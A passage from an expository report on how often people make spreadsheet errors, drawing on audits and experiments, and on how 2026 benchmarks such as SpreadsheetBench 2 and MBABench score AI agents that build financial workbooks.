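| Weighted average | 88 | 94% | 5.2% |

Only 43 of the 88 workbooks have a cell error rate, and 30 of those 43 come from Lawrence and Lee, so their 6.9% largely determines the average. Powell and colleagues went back to that study and found that the 6.9% measured auditors' queries about early drafts, rather than errors in working spreadsheets, which were the subject of Panko's table. Lawrence and Lee described audits of models for financing large projects. The auditors had reviewed the first version of each model and raised "issues" with its developer on 6.9% of the unique formulas. Lawrence and Lee did not define an issue or report how many turned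 out to be errors. The developers then revised the models an average of six times before finishing them.

Without this study, the average falls to 1.3%:

(1 × 1.2 + 2 × 2.2 + 7 × 0.4 + 3 × 3.0) ÷ 13 = 1.3

This estimate is weak too, because it is based on 13 workbooks and mixes different definitions of an error. For instance, Clermont and colleagues found errors in 1,832 of 60,446 cells (3.0%) in three workbooks, but only 241 (0.4%) were quantitative errors. Using 0.4% instead of 3.0% would reduce the average from 1.3% to about 0.7%.

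The share of workbooks with errors changes much less when Lawrence and Lee's 30 files are left out, falling from 94% to 91%. The Tuck audit's figure is also 94%, but the match is partly a coincidence, because that figure includes poor practice, while the accounting firms counted only large or "major" errors.

Panko later dropped the disputed 6.9% cell error rate but kept the conclusion. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, lists 85 workbooks that inspectors had examined intensively, of which 94% had errors. That percentage still includes Lawrence and Lee's models, but the table gives cell error rates only for Hicks (1.2%) and Lukasik (2.2% and 2.5%), so it also omits Butler's 0.4%.

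Another reason not to compare 6.9% with the Tuck group's 1.79% is that Lawrence and Lee divided by unique formulas, while the Tuck group divided by all formulas, including copies. The median Tuck workbook with errors had seven error instances, and the median workbook had 105 or 193 unique formulas, depending on the program. Seven errors in that many unique formulas would be a rate of about 4% to 7%. This estimate is rough, because the medians may not describe the same workbook and one mistake can affect several unique formulas. But it suggests that much of the gap between Panko's 5% and the Tuck group's 1% to 2% could come from the choice of denominator.

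### How many errors the auditors missed

Powell and colleagues accepted that their figures were probably too low, and Panko thinks the audit may have missed a great many errors. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, he and Aurigemma compare the audit with formal software inspections, in which a team reads no more than 100 to 200 lines of code an hour because people miss far more errors at higher speeds. They report that teams of three to five people inspecting commercial spreadsheets spend an average of about 50 hours per person, while the Tuck auditors averaged 3.25 hours on each workbook. Aurigemma and Panko argue that an audit this short, done without an explanation of what the workbook was for, would tend to miss planning errors in particular.

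Aurigemma and Panko also question the finding that software led the Tuck auditors to about 80% of the errors. It could mean that the software was very effective, or that the auditors missed most of the errors that software cannot find. Aurigemma and Panko's own experiment partly supports the second reading. When they ran Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional on spreadsheets built by students, the flags were useful for only about one in 200 opportunities to detect an error. But they did not test the maps, which had helped the Tuck auditors most, and the students' spreadsheets may not resemble working files.

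At 100 to 200 formulas an hour, 3.25 hours is enough to read the unique formulas in the median workbook, which would take about half an hour to two hours, but not all of its formulas, which would take six to thirteen hours. The largest workbooks more clearly needed more time. One had 4,081 unique formulas, which would take at least 20 hours to read at this speed, but the longest audit took 15.3 hours. Powell and colleagues themselves estimated that an effective audit takes five to ten hours.

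Hicks's more thorough inspection also supports Panko. At the telephone company NYNEX, a team of three examined each module of a large budgeting spreadsheet and could question its developer. They found 45 errors, a rate of 1.2%, which implies about 3,750 cells. Because this rate divides the number of errors by the number of cells, the equivalent Tuck figure is 1.8 error instances per 1,000 formulas, about a seventh of Hicks's rate, and not the Tuck range of 0.87% to 1.79%. The comparison is consistent with a substantial undercount by the Tuck auditors, but one spreadsheet cannot show how many errors they missed, and NYNEX's may have been worse than most.

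Researchers could estimate how many errors audits miss. Panko's *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* recommends that several inspectors independently check the same spreadsheets, because the overlap between their findings indicates how many errors remain. Suppose inspector A finds 20 errors, inspector B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B's 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together, the inspectors found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are so hard to see that both inspectors are likely to miss them.

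Auditors who cannot talk to the developer may also report errors that are not there. When the Tuck group did consult developers in its next study, fewer than a third of the issues its researchers had raised turned out to be errors.

### How much the errors change a result

An error rate does not show whether the errors matter, and there was little evidence on this before the Tuck group's work. Hicks found that errors in the NYNEX spreadsheet had changed its results by 1.2%, and Lukasik found a 16% error in the results of one of two spreadsheets. Clermont and colleagues found errors in 3% of cells but saw no wrong values that might have seriously harmed the company. Consultants who audit spreadsheets told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. This is hard to reconcile with the 91% that the accounting firms reported, unless the firms meant something different by a serious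 error or examined much worse files.

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, the Tuck group measured how much each error changed a workbook's results. Five organisations supplied five workbooks each: two consulting companies, a very large financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college. The developers had built the workbooks within the past year and still understood them well. Two researchers examined each workbook independently, combined their findings, and took the agreed issues to the developer. They then sorted the issues into errors, poor practices and cells that were correct. For each error, they corrected the workbook and recorded how much the relevant output changed.

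*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) reproduces the results for each workbook. The researchers raised 381 issues, of which 117 were errors, and 70 of these errors changed a value. (Croll's text gives 177 and 79, but the table's rows add up to 117 and 70.) Sixteen of the 25 workbooks (64%) had at least one error, and 11 (44%) had at least one that changed a value. Both shares are well below 94%, although the sample is small and the organisations had volunteered.

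The table gives the largest effect for ten of the 11 affected workbooks. These effects range from 3.6% to 416% of the output, and from $0.22 million to $110 million. In four workbooks, the largest effect was more than 100%. These amounts are changes in calculated figures and do not show that an organisation lost the money. Powell and colleagues point out that to measure losses, researchers would have to follow a decision from the original problem to its outcome and work out how much of a bad result was due to the spreadsheet.

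Four of the workbooks show how little the number of errors reveals about their size:

| Workbook | Errors | Errors that changed a value | Largest change (%) | Largest change (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7 | 3 | 137 | 110 |
| 2.1 | 6 | 5 | 3.6 | 14 |
| 4.2 | 4 | 2 | 142 | 0.27 |
| 4.5 | 44 | 27 | 39 | 0.22 |

Workbook 4.5 had more than a third of all the errors in the study, but its largest effect in dollars was the smallest of the ten. Workbook 1.3 had only seven errors, but one of them changed a figure by 110 million dollars. The workbooks also rank differently by percentage change than by dollar change. An error in workbook 4.2 changed a figure by 142%, while the largest change in workbook 2.1 was 3.6%. Yet the largest dollar change in workbook 2.1 was about 50 times the largest in workbook 4.2.

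Five of the nine workbooks without errors came from one small consulting company, whose spreadsheets the Tuck researchers called "works of art". Croll argued that this could hardly be luck. Nine of the 20 workbooks from the other organisations, or 45%, had no errors that changed a value. At that rate, the chance of drawing five such workbooks in a row is 0.45⁵, or 1.8%. Croll therefore proposed auditing five randomly chosen spreadsheets from an organisation and concluding that it probably has its errors under control if none of them has an error that changes a result.

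The calculation overstates the evidence about this company. The company selected its own files, and Croll singled it out after seeing its results. Spreadsheets from one firm are also not independent of one another, since colleagues share habits and may check each other's work. An organisation can also pass the test because its auditors missed the errors. The result suggests that some organisations produce much better spreadsheets than others, but it doesn't show which of their practices make the difference.

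### Failures that became public

News reports also help show how severe errors are, because they describe what happened after someone relied on a wrong spreadsheet. Thorne and Collins sorted 121 publicly reported failures into twelve categories, using ChatGPT to suggest broad groups and then checking the cases by hand. They classified 35 failures as formula and logic errors, 19 as data entry errors, and 17 as mistakes in moving or rearranging data. The counts for the smaller categories are less certain, since the paper's text mentions three unclassified cases but its table lists five.

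Data entry errors make up 16% of these failures, but data input errors made up only 1% of the error instances in the Tuck audit. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how common such errors are. The auditors could not check most inputs, whereas someone may discover a wrong payment or vote count by comparing it with an outside record. In 32 of the public cases, the harm did not require a wrong calculation. The most serious was a 2022 spreadsheet from Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose hidden rows exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. A grader that compared only the visible values would have found nothing wrong with that file.

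The severity of a single error is difficult to judge, as the case of Reinhart and Rogoff shows. Their averaging formula left out five countries, which is a reference error in the Tuck group's terms because the formula refers to too few cells. Governments cited their finding, that economic growth falls sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of GDP, to justify austerity.

The effect of such an omission depends on the missing values. Suppose a formula should average 20 countries but leaves out five, and growth in those five is one percentage point higher than in the other 15. The average is then a quarter of a point too low. If growth were the same in both groups, the average would be correct despite the error. Critics also disputed other parts of the analysis, so the difference between the published result and a corrected one reflects more than the formula error. Measuring the effect of that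 error alone requires correcting only the range and comparing the averages, much as the Tuck group did with its 25 workbooks. Even this would not measure how much the error influenced governments, which might have adopted the same policies anyway.

Thorne and Collins conclude that the harm from a spreadsheet error depends on the importance of the decision the spreadsheet supports, not on the error's type or size. Their examples make this plausible. An arithmetic error of £5.2 million contributed to the collapse of the already fragile drinks company Conviviality, while a similar kind of error in a Pennsylvania county led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. But the corpus cannot properly test the conclusion, because it consists mostly of errors that had serious consequences. To find out whether some types are more dangerous than others, researchers would also need to know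 how many errors of each type caused no harm.

### What a benchmark has to state

Suppose an agent built 50 workbooks with the same wrong results as those in the Tuck audit. Its developer could accurately report that 99.1% of its formula cells were right, or that it made about one mistake per 1,000 formulas, while a critic could just as accurately report that 86% of its workbooks contained a wrong result. Benchmark designers therefore have to state whether they count cells, mistakes or files, and anyone comparing two benchmarks needs to check that both count the same thing.

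An agent that copies one correct formula to 1,000 cells lowers its cell error rate with little additional work. A rate per root formula avoids this by counting a copied formula once. Designers should also specify whether they pool all cells or average the rates of separate workbooks, because pooling lets a few very large files dominate the score. Poor practice should be scored separately from errors, since including it doubled the cell error rate in the Tuck audit. If a human or AI judge reports possible errors, the benchmark should count only those that someone has confirmed. Counting unconfirmed ones would repeat the mistake of treating the issues Lawrence and Lee reported as errors.

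A benchmark that counts mistakes would rank workbook 1.3 well above workbook 4.5, and one that weighs them by their effect in dollars would reverse the order. To weigh errors by effect, designers have to choose the important output cells before they see any agent's work, and decide how large a deviation matters. Panko recommends reporting an error's absolute size, its size relative to the correct value, its seriousness in context and the risk it creates for the organisation. He notes that a small error can be very damaging in an annual budget, while a much larger error in a plan to buy another company may matter less than uncertainty about the inputs. A single tolerance would therefore be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others.

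Testers should count mistakes as well as weight them by effect, because the size of an effect depends partly on the inputs in the file, as the omitted countries show. An agent that leaves five rows out of an average has made the same mistake whether the result changes by a quarter of a point or not at all, and that mistake may do more damage in the next workbook.

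## How often people make errors when they build a spreadsheet

Development experiments avoid the undercounting of errors that weakens audits, because the researcher knows the right answer. The researcher can also vary the problem or the instructions and see whether the error rate changes.

### The Wall task

Early experiments found errors in about half or more of the spreadsheets, but some of the problems required accounting knowledge that the participants may have lacked. Panko (1996) introduced the Wall task in *Hitting the Wall* to test whether a lack of accounting knowledge explained the errors. The task is to prepare a bid for building a wall of lava rock or brick. The correct bids are $1,684.80 for lava rock and $1,372.80 for brick.

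Seventy-two business students took the problem home in a sealed envelope, opened it in front of a blank spreadsheet, and had 45 minutes to solve it. Because nobody supervised them, Panko checked that no file was a copy of another. He also gave the task to ten other students in a laboratory, and three made errors.

Panko compared each spreadsheet with a model solution of 25 cells. If the bids were wrong, he identified and corrected the errors until the bids were right. This procedure finds errors that change the bids, but it would not count a benefits rate typed into a formula, because the bids would still be correct.

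The students made 30 errors, and 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) were wrong. The model solution has 25 cells, so the cell error rate was 30 ÷ (72 × 25), or 1.7%. Panko used the size of the model solution because students often packed several steps into one cell, and dividing by the cells they had filled would have given a higher rate. Counting only the model solution's 13 formulas raises the rate to 3.2%.

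Only 6% of the students rated the task as difficult, and those who made errors found it no harder than the others did. Teo and Tan obtained similar results with the same task in 1997, as did Panko and Sprague in 1998. Researchers have used it so often that *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023), which gave the task to a language model, calls it "a benchmark in spreadsheet error creation".

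### A harder problem

Students did much worse when they had to project a company's income. *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko and Halverson, 1996) used a problem whose model solution has 42 cells, half of them formulas. The study excluded accounting and finance students and had the others work alone, in pairs or in groups of four. *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (Panko and Halverson, 2001) later compared people working alone with groups of three.

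*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) gives the wording of a simplified version of the task. A company sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. In the first year it sells 3,000 cookers at 200 dollars each, and each cooker costs 40 dollars in materials and 25 in labour. The owner earns 80,000 dollars, a manager 60,000 and each of three salespeople 30,000. Rent is 3,000 dollars a month and income tax is 25%. Most of these numbers change in the second year. Income after tax should be 104,250 dollars in the first year and 172,650 in the second. Someone who enters one salesperson's salary instead of three gets 149,250 dollars for the first year.

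The table shows the main results for undergraduates. The figures for Teo and Tan and for Panko and Sprague come from Panko's 2000 compilation.

| Study | Task | Who built the spreadsheets | Spreadsheets with errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, 1996 | Wall | 72 people alone | 38% | 1.7% |
| Teo and Tan, 1997 | Wall | 168 people alone | 42% | 2.1% |
| Panko and Sprague, 1998 | Wall | 102 people alone | 35% | 2.2% |
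| Panko and Halverson, 1996 | Income | 42 people alone | 79% | 5.6% |
| Panko and Halverson, 1996 | Income | 23 pairs | 78% | 3.8% |
| Panko and Halverson, 1996 | Income | 11 groups of four | 64% | 1.9% |
| Panko and Halverson, 2001 | Income | 35 people alone | 86% | 4.6% |
| Panko and Halverson, 2001 | Income | 15 groups of three | 27% | 1.0% |

People make more errors on the income projection than on the Wall task. The projection is longer, which gives them more chances to make an error, and their error rate per cell is also more than twice as high.

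Groups of three made 78% fewer errors than people working alone. Groups were good at noticing omissions but worse at noticing typing slips, because these happened quickly and the other members were often looking away from the screen. The groups of three that worked together most smoothly were more likely to make errors than the others.

Different students did the two tasks, which could explain part of the gap. For *The Wall and The Ball*, Irons (2008) gave two problems to the same 11 people, mostly academics. One was the Wall task in metres. The other asked for the cost of the fabric and gas for a passenger balloon. Solving it required the surface area and volume of a sphere and a law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume. Two of the 11 wall spreadsheets were wrong (18%), compared with five of the seven balloon spreadsheets (71%). The cell error rates were 1.67% and 11.86%, but with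 so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

Four people never submitted a spreadsheet for the balloon task, and several participants told Irons the task was too hard. If these four count as failures, the failure rate is nine out of 11, or 82%. Designers of agent tests likewise have to decide whether to count a run as a failure when the agent gives up or runs out of time. Irons also asked whether the balloon task measures spreadsheet skill at all, since people might have made the same errors in algebra on paper.

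### How the wording affects the errors

Eleven of the 30 errors in Panko's first Wall experiment came from students forgetting that each crew had two workers. The problem states that "Both walls will be built by crews of two" and then that crews work "three eight-hour days". Students had to remember three numbers from these two short sentences and multiply them. Panko thought this might have overloaded their memories. If different wording had prevented all 11 errors and caused no new ones, the cell error rate would have been 1.1% instead of 1.7%.

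Panko blames the wording of the same passage for the unusually large share of omissions in his experiment with Sprague. He reports that almost all of them involved the number of workers, days or hours. The next table compares the types of error in three experiments.

| Experiment | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 1996 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Wall, Panko and Sprague | 44% | 3% | 53% |
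| Income, Panko and Halverson, 2001 | 45% | 23% | 31% |

These percentages are shares of all errors, so omissions can make up a large share because other errors are rare. Multiplying each share by the cell error rate for undergraduates working alone gives a rough estimate of how common each type was. Omissions come to about 1.2 per 100 cells in Panko and Sprague's experiment, which used the Wall task, and 1.4 in the income experiment. Mechanical errors come to less than 0.1 per 100 cells in the Wall task and about 1.1 in the income experiment. So the wording explains where people made omissions in the Wall task, but much of the difference between the two experiments' error mixes comes from the near absence of mechanical errors in the Wall task. To measure the effect of the wording itself, researchers would have to give two versions of the same problem to similar people, as Panko suggested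 in 1996.

The error rate also depends on whether omissions count as errors. In Brown and Gould's 1987 study, nine experienced users each built three spreadsheets. According to Panko, 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors if omissions did not count and 63% if they did. Five of the 27 spreadsheets were therefore wrong only because something was missing. A grader that checked the formulas in those five files without knowing what the problem required would have passed them.

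Instructions can also affect how carefully people work. In the overconfidence study, Panko first asked 35 students who had worked alone on the income projection how likely they were to have made an error. Their average estimate was 18%, but 86% had made one. In a second experiment, he gave 55 students both the Wall task and an income projection. He warned 28 of them, in bold type, that 40% of earlier participants had made errors on the wall and 80% on the projection. Seven of these students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27. With so few students, chance could explain the difference, but an agent's instructions could have a similar effect. Two benchmarks that use the same files may give different scores if only one includes an instruction to expect mistakes and check for them.

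### Panko's claim of a common error rate

Panko argues that these results fit a general pattern. Researchers who study human error measure a base error rate, the average number of errors per 100 actions over a long period. In the 1980s, they found nearly identical rates for tasks of similar mental difficulty. Panko puts the usual rate at 1% to 5% for simple but non-trivial tasks such as calculating, writing a sentence or writing a line of a program. Simpler actions have lower rates, such as about one error in 200 for flipping switches.

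Panko's main evidence from outside spreadsheets comes from four large datasets on professional programming. More than 6,000 code inspections found errors in 1.9% of lines, and the National Software Quality Experiment found them in 2.0%. The rate was 3.2% in 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems and 3.7% in 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. For spreadsheets, the average cell error rate was 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which a total of 967 people worked alone on various tasks.

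The similarity between the two error rates is good evidence that spreadsheet users are not unusually careless. It also makes it unlikely that errors occur only in badly designed experiments, since the programmers were doing their normal jobs. It is weaker evidence that people make errors at the same rate in both tasks, because a line of code and a spreadsheet cell may require very different amounts of thought. The spreadsheet experiments also come much closer to counting every error than the programming figures, which include only the errors that inspectors found. Panko estimates that inspection teams miss about a fifth.

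The average of 3.9% also depends on which tasks researchers chose. In the table of results above, undergraduates working alone had error rates of about 2% on the Wall task and about 5% on the income projection, so an average across both describes neither task well. Averaging Teo and Tan, Panko and Sprague, and the two income experiments gives 3.6% if each study counts equally but 2.8% if each participant does, because most participants did the Wall task. Both figures leave out the 1996 experiment, whose students may also be in the 1998 study.

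The studies in Panko's 2000 compilation counted errors in different ways. Hassinen counted only formula cells and found errors in 4.3% of them. By that method, the rate for people working alone in the first income experiment would be 11.2% instead of 5.6%, because only half of the 42 cells contain formulas. Janvrin and Morrison counted only cells that link worksheets and found rates of 7% to 17%. Olson and Nilsen found a rate of 21%, but they counted errors before participants could correct them. An agent's error rate would also depend on whether it was calculated from the first version of each formula or from the finished workbook.

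Panko accepts that the rate varies with conditions. He cites estimates by Swain and Guttman that moderately high stress multiplies a skilled person's error rate by five on a task that involves diagnosis and decisions. That would raise a rate of 2% to 10%. Allowing for such variation makes the claim more realistic but harder to test, because someone can always attribute a rate above 5% to a more difficult task or more stressful conditions. A fair test would require researchers to rate the difficulty of several tasks in advance and then see whether tasks with the same rating produce the same error rate.

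Error rates varied widely in the Tuck audit, where one workbook had errors in 28% of its formula cells, so an average is a poor guide to any particular file. The experiments also have limits. Panko acknowledges in his advice on methods that researchers have used only a few tasks and too many students, and he calls the Wall task "especially problematic" because it is so simple.

### Operations that mislead many users

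People constantly sort tables and add rows in working spreadsheets, but none of these problems requires them to do either. *Kale* reports an experiment on such changes. Twelve people used Google Sheets, and 13 others used Kale, a prototype spreadsheet program that restricts how formulas can refer to cells. Most participants were in their twenties, and the Google Sheets group rated their experience at an average of 5.5 out of 10. Participants had an hour for four tasks. In each task they had to write formulas or fill in a table, and in three they then had to rearrange or extend the data.

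In one task, participants calculated the average test score of the students in Class A, who occupied the first few rows of a gradebook. They then sorted the whole table by surname. The formula still referred to the same rows, but these now contained students from other classes, so the average became wrong without anyone editing the formula.

The table shows how many Google Sheets users finished with a wrong result. It leaves out people who did not reach the risky step or whose other errors prevented the problem from arising.

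| Operation | What can go wrong | Users who finished with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rows or columns beside a range (three cases) | The formula does not include the new data | 7 of 12, 10 of 12 and 5 of 10 |
| Sorting a table | The formula refers to the same positions, which now hold other data | 5 of 9 |
| Sorting a table with named cells | The name stays in its old position when the value moves | 7 of 9 |
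| Moving the first or last row of a range | The range stretches to include unrelated rows | 3 of 10 |
| Copying a formula | The reference shifts to the wrong cell | 0 of 11 |

Copying a formula can cause the same error as the missing dollar signs in the wall workbook, but everyone avoided that error. Some used dollar signs, while others named the cell or hard-coded the number. Sorting and adding rows caused far more trouble, perhaps because the error appears in a formula the user is no longer looking at. In a separate survey of five graduate students, most knew what dollar signs do, but none could predict what happens to a formula when someone inserts a row directly above its range.

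These rates are far above Panko's 1% to 5%, but *Kale* used tasks designed to trigger these errors and did not measure how often the same situations arise in ordinary work. Both sets of figures could be correct. Suppose that one in 50 of a person's actions is a sort that could break a formula, and that 56% of those sorts do. Sorting would then add about 1.1 errors per 100 actions, which is within Panko's range. A low average error rate can therefore hide an operation that more than half of people get wrong.

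An error rate therefore depends on the task's wording and the operations it requires, as well as on the person or agent doing it. A benchmark that consists mostly of new workbooks built from short problems provides little evidence of how an agent will handle a gradebook that needs sorting. Testers also can't assume that agents fail at the same operations as people, since an agent may rearrange a table by running a program instead of using the menus. A benchmark should include operations such as sorting and rearranging tables, and report the error rate for each one separately. It should also publish the exact instructions for at least some tasks, so that others can check whether a single sentence caused many of the errors, as the one about the crew did.

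## How current benchmarks score agents on workbooks

To grade a workbook, a benchmark can compare it with a reference solution, check it against a list of criteria, or do both. The choice determines which errors count. If an agent calculates the lava rock bid elsewhere and types 1,684.80 into the bid cell, the value matches the reference solution, but the workbook fails any criterion that requires a formula. Four benchmarks from 2026 combine these methods differently. On three of them, the best agents passed fewer than 40% of the tasks. Yet in December 2026, the top agents scored 98% on a set of browser-based office tasks.

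### Comparing cells with a reference solution

*SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026, scores agents almost entirely against a reference solution. In 197 of its 321 tasks, the agent fills in missing parts of a workbook, which is a financial model in 100 tasks and a simpler template in 97. In another 100 tasks it repairs damaged workbooks, and in the remaining 24 it makes charts. The workbooks average 11.8 worksheets overall. The financial models average 15.3 worksheets and 1,165 cells to change, while the templates average 1.2 worksheets and 66 cells. In one financial model, the agent has to calculate five years of tax (zero in any year without a profit), transport costs as a share of revenue, growth rates and vehicle depreciation without disturbing the existing layout.

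The table shows how eight models did on the tasks that ask for missing content. "Cells" is the average share of the cells that needed changing that ended up with the right value, and "tasks" is task accuracy.

| Model | Templates: cells | Templates: tasks | Financial models: cells | Financial models: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.97% | 52.58% | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.84% | 35.05% | 87.07% | 33.00% |
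| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.06% | 28.87% | 85.26% | 31.00% |
| GLM-5 | 66.60% | 17.53% | 78.44% | 22.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.19% | 25.77% | 59.78% | 7.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.08% | 18.56% | 64.86% | 15.00% |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.62% | 17.53% | 69.59% | 10.00% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50.14% | 7.22% | 62.05% | 8.00% |

In the financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 got almost 90% of the cells right but passed only 34% of the tasks, because a single wrong cell fails a task. Its overall score was 34.89%, including the charts, which an AI model grades. Without the charts, it got 97 of 297 workbooks entirely right, or 32.7%.

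The top three results on the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard date from 26 March 2026, and all three developers have since released much stronger models. Newer models would probably do better on these tasks too, since Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on *GDP.xlsx*, the benchmark of professionals' requests. On a different test of building financial models, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.67% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.94% as of October 2026. These scores don't show that accuracy on such work has doubled since March, because the tasks are different and "accuracy" can refer to a share of tasks, of questions or of criteria.

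Comparing cells with a reference is fair only if no other answer is right. The experts who built *SpreadsheetBench 2* tried to ensure this by dropping about 80 of their roughly 400 initial tasks and repairing 96 of those they kept. Even so, one of the failures they describe is debatable. Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate Procter & Gamble's debt-to-equity ratio. It counted both long-term and short-term borrowing as debt, as the formula in the next row did, and got 0.4591 in one cell. The reference counts only long-term borrowing and has 0.2265. According to *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the reference follows the usual convention, but analysts use both definitions. A reviewer could have asked the agent to state its definition instead of marking the formula wrong, which is all a comparison of cells can do.

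The same agent failed much more clearly on a model of a bank. It wrote standard formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but they referred to the wrong rows. Only 3 of the 73 cells were right, and one of its entries caused an error in a formula that had worked before.

### Grading financial models against criteria

Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) argue in *MBABench* that a financial model needs more than matching values, because an analyst's managers and clients will question its assumptions and try out others. The benchmark first appeared in May 2026, and a revised version includes AI models from the summer. Its 202 tasks come from two financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one competition task from 2015, the agent receives a PDF about the purchase of Macrohard, a fictional company. The agent has to build a linked profit and loss statement, balance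 sheet and cash flow statement, then calculate the investor's return over ten years.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the reference solution and the criteria, then gives a pass or fail on each criterion for accuracy, formulas and format. These results combine into a weighted score out of 100. On easy tasks, which need no deep knowledge of finance, the best score was 92.4, by Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. But on medium-hard tasks the best score was only 72.6, by GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

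The judge can find errors that a comparison of values would miss. In one task, an agent had to add up the last four quarters' earnings but used a window that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answers were still right, but the judge detected the wrong window and failed the workbook. A judge that interprets formulas can also make mistakes, though. Its verdicts matched the experts' in 92% of 408 decisions.

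Five months later, the same research group published a harder successor, MBABench-2.0. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes 101 tasks that finance experts wrote for the benchmark. The agent receives a workbook containing only instructions, assumptions, supporting data and questions, and has to design the financial model itself. The longest task would take a modeller with at least three years of experience an estimated 33 hours.

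The benchmark has 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task and 36 apply only where relevant. For example, a model with a timeline should have one labelled start date, and changing it should shift every period. Other criteria require visibly marked input cells, totals that match their parts and formulas that a reviewer can follow. The agents do not see the criteria, but they receive a document of "house standards", similar to a firm's internal guidelines, which sets conventions that vary between firms, such as whether to show costs as negative numbers.

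Fixed rules check 20 criteria, including whether every question has the right answer, and an AI judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109. When experts graded 12 workbooks, they found that the judge had wrongly reported a violation in 1.82% of the cases where the workbook met the criterion. This sounds negligible, but with 109 criteria a perfect workbook would receive about two false alarms on average. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of receiving none is:

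0.9818¹⁰⁹ = 0.14

The judge sometimes reports violations that don't exist, so requiring a report with no violations would fail 86% of perfect workbooks. Poeltl and colleagues instead allow one violation among the 12 most important criteria, two among the 41 "highly important" ones, three among the 52 "important" ones and two among the 24 least important. The answers to the questions must still all be right. Under this rule, a perfect workbook passes 94.6% of the time. Some faulty workbooks also pass, because the rule allows some violations and the judge missed 11.1% of the real ones. The pass rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

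In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest pass rate, 16%. Each agent tried each task once, so the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points.

Wrong numbers explain only part of the failures. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly in 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and in 45% of the hard ones. In one task, the agent must produce a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days and answer 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered them all correctly, but its workbook still failed because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period, and the workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially.

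Poeltl and colleagues traced 44% of the attempts with wrong answers to misread instructions and 28% to poor professional judgement. On the 130-question task, for example, seven agents reported the balance of the shareholders' capital (933.6 million) instead of the amount of cash that had moved (26.4 million). In only 11% of the attempts with wrong answers was the cause an agent building the model incorrectly from clear instructions. Panko would have called most of the agents' errors planning errors if people had made them.

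*MBABench-2.0* also gives each workbook a weighted score, but correct answers account for only 10.36% of the weight. Many criteria concern format and structure, so an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1, although no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. For the same reason, a score of 92.4 on the original *MBABench* does not mean that 92.4% of the workbooks were right.

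### Grading a written answer

Garre and colleagues grade only the agent's written answer and ignore any file it creates. Their 70 requests concern 58 Excel workbooks and 12 plain data files from 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and law. The median file has about 3,600 filled cells, and the largest has more than 300,000. The agent usually has to work out where to look, since 58 of the 70 requests don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet". One request is for the location of an electrical cabinet whose label appears only in a diagram pasted onto a worksheet.

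One of the three public tasks concerns "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break clause lets a tenant or landlord end a lease early. Nine leases qualify. Muse Spark 1.3 found the six whose discounts were ending and gave the right rental values, but it left out three that qualified only because the tenant could leave early. These were on a separate worksheet, where a filter hid one of them. Every entry in the list was correct, but a manager using it to forecast rent would have overlooked three tenants who might leave.

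The answer failed because one criterion required it to list every qualifying lease. Of the 791 criteria, 97 require a complete list and 72 forbid extra items. Another 357 require a particular fact or value, 140 forbid a specific mistake, and 124 apply only if the answer mentions a certain item. The remaining criterion only permits an extra remark. A blank answer would meet 263 of the 791 (33%) because it would make none of the forbidden mistakes, so the share of criteria met would be a poor measure of success.

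In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. The median score of the 20 configurations was 19.3%. Because the benchmark has only 70 tasks, Gemini's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 percentage points, so a different set of tasks might have put another model first.

These scores also depend on how unfinished attempts are counted. An attempt that runs out of time after 60 minutes is excluded, while one that uses up its 200 turns counts as a failure. Excluding timeouts can inflate the score of an agent that times out mostly on hard tasks.

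### Four hard cases for a grader

The benchmarks would treat the same imperfect piece of work quite differently. The table follows from their published grading rules.

| Case | *SpreadsheetBench 2* | *MBABench* | *MBABench-2.0* | *GDP.xlsx* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct number typed in place of a formula | Counts as right | Fails the criterion on hard-coding | Fails the task if the number answers a question | Makes no difference |
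| A different but valid layout | Counts as wrong if values are in other cells | Acceptable if the judge finds it logical | Acceptable if it follows the house standards | Acceptable unless the request sets a format |
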